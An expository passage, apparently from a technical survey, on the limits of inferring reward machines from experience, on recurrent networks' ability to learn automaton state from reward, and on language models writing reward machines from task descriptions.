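Gold proved in 1967 that examples of success alone are not enough to identify every regular task, and the same difficulty arises for the larger classes. Suppose a learner can identify every finite task language over the single event A. It is shown the trace A until it settles on {A}, then AA until it settles on {A, AA}, and so on. The examples eventually include every trace $A^n$, but the learner keeps changing its answer, so it never identifies the task "visit A any number of times". An agent that only watches successful demonstrations has this problem.

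An agent that acts for itself also sees failures. If it sees the result of every trace at some point, it can in principle identify any deterministic context-free task. It goes through a list of all deterministic stack machines and always uses the first one that fits the data so far. It eventually reaches a correct machine and keeps it, but nobody can say in advance when. Gold showed that no method can do the same for all decidable tasks.

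Efficient inference is harder still. The algorithms for regular tasks work because each class of equivalent histories becomes one state. In the matching-visits task, no two of the histories A, AA, AAA and so on are equivalent, so Angluin's table never stops growing. The learner would produce ever larger finite machines, each correct only up to some count.

A stack machine avoids this by dividing its memory between states and stack, but the agent cannot tell from the events or rewards when the machine pushes or pops. In the 1990s, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn context-free grammars in general, even with membership queries. Deterministic tasks could be easier. If the machine has two counters, even checking a finished hypothesis is impossible in general, because no program can decide whether two such machines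 always give the same rewards.

As of December 2026, no published method seems to infer a pushdown or counting reward machine from an agent's experience. One special case looks within reach if the designer supplies the hardest part of the machine by telling the agent that A adds 1 to a counter and C subtracts 1. The agent can then run the counter itself and label each event with whether the counter is now zero. With these labels, matching visits becomes a regular task with three states (collecting, delivering and finished), which the algorithm of Xu and colleagues could infer.

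### Neural networks as memory

A recurrent neural network can develop its own memory without anyone choosing a class of machine. Researchers can test whether it has learned the rule by giving it longer strings than it saw in training.

In 2022, Delétang and colleagues tested neural networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, training them on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Simple recurrent networks generalised on regular tasks. LSTMs, which have a more elaborate memory cell, also generalised on tasks that need a counter. Only networks with an attached stack or tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, failed to generalise even on some regular tasks.

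Later tests support the result for regular tasks. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained networks to report the current state of a finite automaton. A GRU, another common recurrent network, was always right, even on strings four times as long as those in training. A transformer did no better than chance on longer strings when it had to track whether the number of ones was even.

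*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) includes a task that resembles the treasure hunt. The agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order. GRUs and LSTMs learned the task, while three newer designs (RetNet, Mamba-2 and GatedDeltaNet) either failed or succeeded less than half the time. The task is regular because there are always ten symbols, so the result does not show that a GRU can replace a stack.

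### When reward alone teaches the state

A network that can store the right information may still fail to learn to do so from rewards, as the recurrent agent did in the ball-touching task. Allchin tested this with hidden automata. At each step the agent chooses the next symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but not the automaton's state, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier to read the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

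Suppose the number of ones must be even at the end. An agent that tracks whether the count is even succeeds whenever it controls the last symbol and half the time otherwise, so its success rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time. A2C, a basic learning algorithm, never beat random play, even with five times the usual training, and its network contained almost no information about the state. PPO reached about 80 per cent of the best possible rate.

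The difficulty depends on whether any event takes two different states of the automaton to the same state. If none does, the automaton is a permutation automaton. The automaton for "visit A an even number of times" is an example, since A swaps its two states and the other events leave the state unchanged. The one for "A then B" is not, because the event A leads to $u_1$ from both $u_0$ and $u_1$.

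Allchin trained GRU agents with PPO on 153 random automata with three to seven states. The network failed to encode the state adequately for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the 50 others. With supervised training, the same kind of network could represent the state in every case, so the failures came from reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that one random symbol near the end can cancel the effect of everything the agent did earlier, so the reward carries little information about its early actions.

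Agents rarely did well without knowing the state, earning at least 85 per cent of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 failures. Small hints helped a lot. On a counter that cycles through five values, an extra symbol that revealed the state one time in ten was enough for agents to earn 90 per cent of the best reward. Permutation automata may also be uncommon in practice. Allchin extracted automata from seven real logs of processes such as loan applications and traffic fines, and agents could learn all of them. A barcode checksum, by contrast, was a permutation automaton, and the agent did not learn its state.

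Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the reward instead. In one of their environments, the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. With a reward only at the end, all five types of network with memory succeeded in at most 20 per cent of test episodes. A bonus for visiting new places raised this to 63 per cent for GatedDeltaNet and 56 per cent for RetNet, but only to about 18 per cent for GRUs and LSTMs. This reversed their ranking on the ten-symbol task. With a small reward for each correct step, RetNet reached 75 per cent. With a small penalty for each wrong step and no bonus, every network had a final success rate of zero, although the best policy was the same. The experiments did not examine what the networks stored.

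### Machines written by a language model

If someone can describe the task in words, a language model can write the machine before training starts. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tested this with the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B on twelve tasks, such as visiting six objects in a required order of colours. The model first listed the relevant events and then wrote a reward machine, ten times for each task. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine matched an expert's on all traces of up to 15 steps. The other six machines were malformed, for example because they were not deterministic, so a program could have caught such errors and asked the model to try again.

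With the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct when the model was asked to split each task into independent parts, which a program then combined. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 were correct. Most of the errors were in tasks whose parts the agent could complete in any order, which requires a state for every combination of finished parts.

Recognising the events was harder than writing the machine. Parac and Ardon had the same model act as a labelling function for images. On a simple grid, 99.6 per cent of its labels were correct. In a simulated robot scene, it was right about whether a window was fully open only 59 per cent of the time, less than the 64 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no".

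Even rare labelling errors matter, because one wrong event can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. When Parac and Ardon flipped 2 per cent of the correct labels at random in the colour-order task, the machine's state was wrong at some point in 46 per cent of episodes, and the agent's success rate fell from 98 to 55 per cent. An agent that kept a probability for each machine state, instead of treating every label as correct, succeeded 79 per cent of the time.

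Parac and Ardon used expert-written machines for these training runs, so the success rates do not reflect errors in the generated machines. All twelve tasks are regular, and so was the errand for which Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT write an automaton. Nobody seems to have measured how often a language model writes a correct counting or pushdown reward machine.
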